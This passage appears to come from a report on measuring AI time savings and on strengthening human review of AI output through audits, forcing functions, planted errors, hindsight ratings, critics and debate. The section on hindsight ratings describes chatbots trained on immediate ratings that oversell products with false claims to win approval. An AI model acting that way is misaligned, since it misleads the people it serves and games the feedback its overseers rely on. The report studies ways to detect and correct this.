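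A study's result also depends on which kind of average it uses. In one of Lijo's examples, a tool makes the typical task 10.5% slower but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it saves most on the longest tasks. A worker who said the tool saved her time overall would be right, even though a study of the typical task would show a slowdown.

Timing alone can also make careless work look efficient. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. Lijo therefore recommends that somebody audit the finished work for errors without knowing whether the worker had AI. If the tool saves a fraction τ of the average unaided time T, and raises the share of work containing an error by δ, it pays only when an error costs less than

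λ* = τ · T / δ.

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The audit adds to the cost of the trial, but without it nobody can tell which analyst saved more time.

### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

METR (2026) used 5,305 records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate how much faster they worked with AI. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. For the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed something, counting each period once however many agents were running. By this measure, the seven staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI.

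METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates available for comparison, and mostly higher. When several staff estimated their own speed-up for a day's work, every answer was lower than the figure from their records. The model's tendency to guess high is a simpler explanation for this gap than staff underestimating AI's help, which users rarely seem to do.

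Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adapted the method to finished work by studying 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each merged change would have taken one engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of estimated work. A year earlier the share was 2.0%, but that was only two of 101 days.

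The three models ranked the changes by size in much the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but their estimates of the sizes differed. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The 8.2% therefore depends heavily on the scale of their estimates. About 25% of days contained at least 12 hours of estimated work, so if the true times were twice the estimates, those days would each contain at least 24 hours of work. The rise over the year is more believable than the level if the models' error stayed the same, but that error may have changed, for example if agents now write longer code for the same job.

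Epoch AI also calls its result an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR raises a similar objection to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory. They judged from chats with Claude that AI makes tasks five times as fast. Claude was in regular use for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, which gave a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time, and the same saving may not apply to the rest of that 11%.

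### Auditing ratings against outcomes

An outcome audit takes a random sample of rated conversations and checks whether each task succeeded. Suppose a company samples 400 conversations that users rated satisfactory and finds that the task failed in 80 of them. The estimated failure rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 24%.

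As with the customer-service panel, that figure means little without the failure rate among all conversations, so the company has to audit the others too. Suppose 6,000 of its 10,000 conversations had satisfactory ratings, and 120 of 400 sampled from the remaining 4,000 (30%) had failed. The overall failure rate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. The two groups' failure rates differ by 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 6, so the ratings carry some information. About 63% of successes and 50% of failures received a satisfactory rating, which gives a likelihood ratio L of about 1.26. A developer could use such ratings to look for trends but could hardly rely on a single rating to show that a particular order went through.

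The interval of 4 points covers only sampling error, not failures the auditors miss. If they recognise four failures in five, the sample contained 100 failures rather than the 80 they found, and the true rate is 25%. Auditors also need access to evidence, as Bodhwani and colleagues' AI judges did, because an auditor who reads only the agent's messages will repeat the user's mistakes.

Because audits are expensive, Bodhwani and colleagues suggest auditing a representative set of tasks, then using a cheap AI judge wherever the audit shows it works, and auditing again when the system changes. The AI judge given the most information almost never ranked the worse of two agents higher when their success rates were far apart. When the rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, so a company choosing between two similar versions would still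 need to check outcomes. Bodhwani and colleagues also tried to use audit results to correct the judge's scores, but the correction did not carry over to new cases.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Audits measure errors in judgement but do not prevent them. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, mainly to reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions (described in He et al.). In the first, people gave their own answer and could then change it. In the second, they saw the AI's answer only if they asked, and in the third, they had to wait for it. These steps reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's answers did.

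However, the steps that most reduced overreliance were often the ones that Buçinca's participants found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Answering before seeing the AI's response also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and it helps little if the person has no idea of the answer.

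Ghosh and colleagues tested gentler prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. But participants considered the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose between the prompts by user ratings would have kept the less effective one. Asking both questions brought no clear extra benefit and may have been worse.

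Steps that force people to slow down do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The steps worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones most in need of help. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Making an answer easier to check may therefore help more than slowing the person down.

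### Showing the AI's uncertainty or its evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how much of an AI's work reviewers should see. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, and the majority verdict of several people got 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone.

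The AI's uncertainty was thus a good guide to which sentences needed a person. Showing it to that person was less successful. Jain and colleagues gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output on the doubtful sentences:

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
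| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |

Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the verdict, they gained more from the AI's correct answers but followed more of its mistakes, and adding a confidence score did not prevent this. Expressing the AI's confidence in words may work better, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

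When Jain and colleagues gave people the evidence and combined their verdicts with the AI's, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided people and the AI together reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that tests such a tool on new reviewers would need to repeat the test as they improve.

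People also have to look for the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed those defects.

### Feedback on past judgements

One way to correct users' judgements is to show them how far off they were. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants answered six logic questions with AI advice and estimated how many they had got right. Some then answered four more questions, and saw the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes, before a second set of six. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score and received this feedback, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

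But those who had at first underrated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's mistakes may have made these participants feel superior to it and so use its advice less well.

Regression to the mean could account for much of both changes. The analysis picked out people whose first estimate was wrong, and their second would probably have been closer even without feedback. Many who underrated themselves had also been lucky in the first set, so their scores would tend to fall. Across all participants, including those who got no feedback, the feedback made no significant difference to final accuracy or to how people used the advice.

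The evidence for feedback is stronger when people make the same kind of judgement many times and learn the right answer each time, as those counting asterisks did. To give people feedback on how much time they saved, somebody first has to measure it. A company could ask staff to estimate their savings and then show them the result of a randomised trial, but it would have to pay for the trial, and the result would be the group's average saving, not each person's.

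### Planted errors

A person reviewing an AI's work can't tell how many errors she misses. An organisation can estimate the number by inserting errors and counting how many she catches. If she catches 30 of 50, her catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 points. If she also found 12 genuine errors in 1,000 outputs, the best estimate is that the outputs contained 12 / 0.6 = 20 and she missed eight. With the uncertainty in her catch rate alone, the total could be anywhere from 16 to 26.

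In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos by changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each. Their agreement separated 26 altered scores from 80 sound ones with an AUC of 0.77. That is a fair result, but it leaves plenty of room for missed errors, even though the changes were large, anyone could check them against the video, and participants were told to verify the scores rather than copy them.

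It is still far better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. The two tests differ in many ways, including that Dong and colleagues' participants had already formed their own opinion and met up to three planted errors in every ten scores. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes probably stay alert, so a test with many planted errors may overstate how many they catch in ordinary work. A test with few planted errors is more realistic but takes much longer to give a precise figure.

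Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The systems would have had a perfect combined score on a test with only inserted mistakes. It is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, so the best system may not catch 71% of real errors.

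Planting errors has other drawbacks. Somebody has to remove each one before it reaches a customer or patient, and reviewers spend time correcting problems the organisation created.

### Collecting ratings after the consequences

If people misjudge an answer because they can't foresee its results, developers can ask them to rate it later, once the results are known. But waiting is slow and may let people come to harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the results instead. In the paper's main example, a shopper asks a chatbot which television to buy and makes a choice. A language model then works out whether the chosen set meets the shopper's needs, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after learning this.

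Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to oversell, because the simulator works from the facts about the product, not the chatbot's description. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution can raise a shopper's hopes, but it can't change the simulated result.

Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with hindsight, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. They scored each outcome by its true value to the shopper. An unsuitable product scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

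| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, shoppers who used the first model would have done better to buy nothing. Its immediate ratings were almost the same as the second model's, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second model.

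This is good evidence that later ratings can correct the problem when the result is easy to state. But the models were small, another AI supplied the ratings used in training, and shopping has a clear test of success. To simulate the effects of advice about a marriage, a model would have to predict how two people would behave over months, and its errors could favour one kind of advice.

### AI critics

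An AI critic points out possible errors in another AI's output for a person to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people reviewing computer code wrote much more comprehensive critiques with a critic's help than without it. The critic alone was about as comprehensive as the person and critic together, but it raised more trivial or imaginary problems, so the person helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes that critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent them.

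Several critics together can find more errors than one, as Litvak's combined total of 93 shows. They may also raise more false alarms, which Litvak did not count, and a reviewer who has to dismiss dozens of them may start dismissing real errors too.

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not benefit. The paper also concludes that the improvement carries over to related topics, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p = 1.0). In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were no more accurate with a one-round debate than when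 working alone, and they did significantly better with plain evidence.

An AI critic can also distort the judgements it is meant to correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI that wrote it. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled real disagreements, or it may have pulled everyone towards one opinion. If it did the latter, averaging the four ratings would not remove an error they all took from the critique.

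Whether a critic helps overall depends on whether people keep checking for themselves. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors alone, a critic catches 70%, and neither is more likely to miss an error that the other misses. If the reviewer still checks everything and accepts every correct warning, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%. If she checks only what the critic flags, they catch 70%. With a critic that catches 40%, the figures are 70% and 40%, so a reviewer who checked only what it flagged would catch fewer errors than the 50% she catches alone.

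Planted errors can show which of these is happening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across the work of a company's AI agents and measuring the share that neither the AI monitors nor the staff find. For a single reviewer, the most useful planted errors are ones that the critic is known to miss. If she caught half of these before she had the critic and catches a tenth afterwards, she has started to assume that work is correct when the critic flags nothing.
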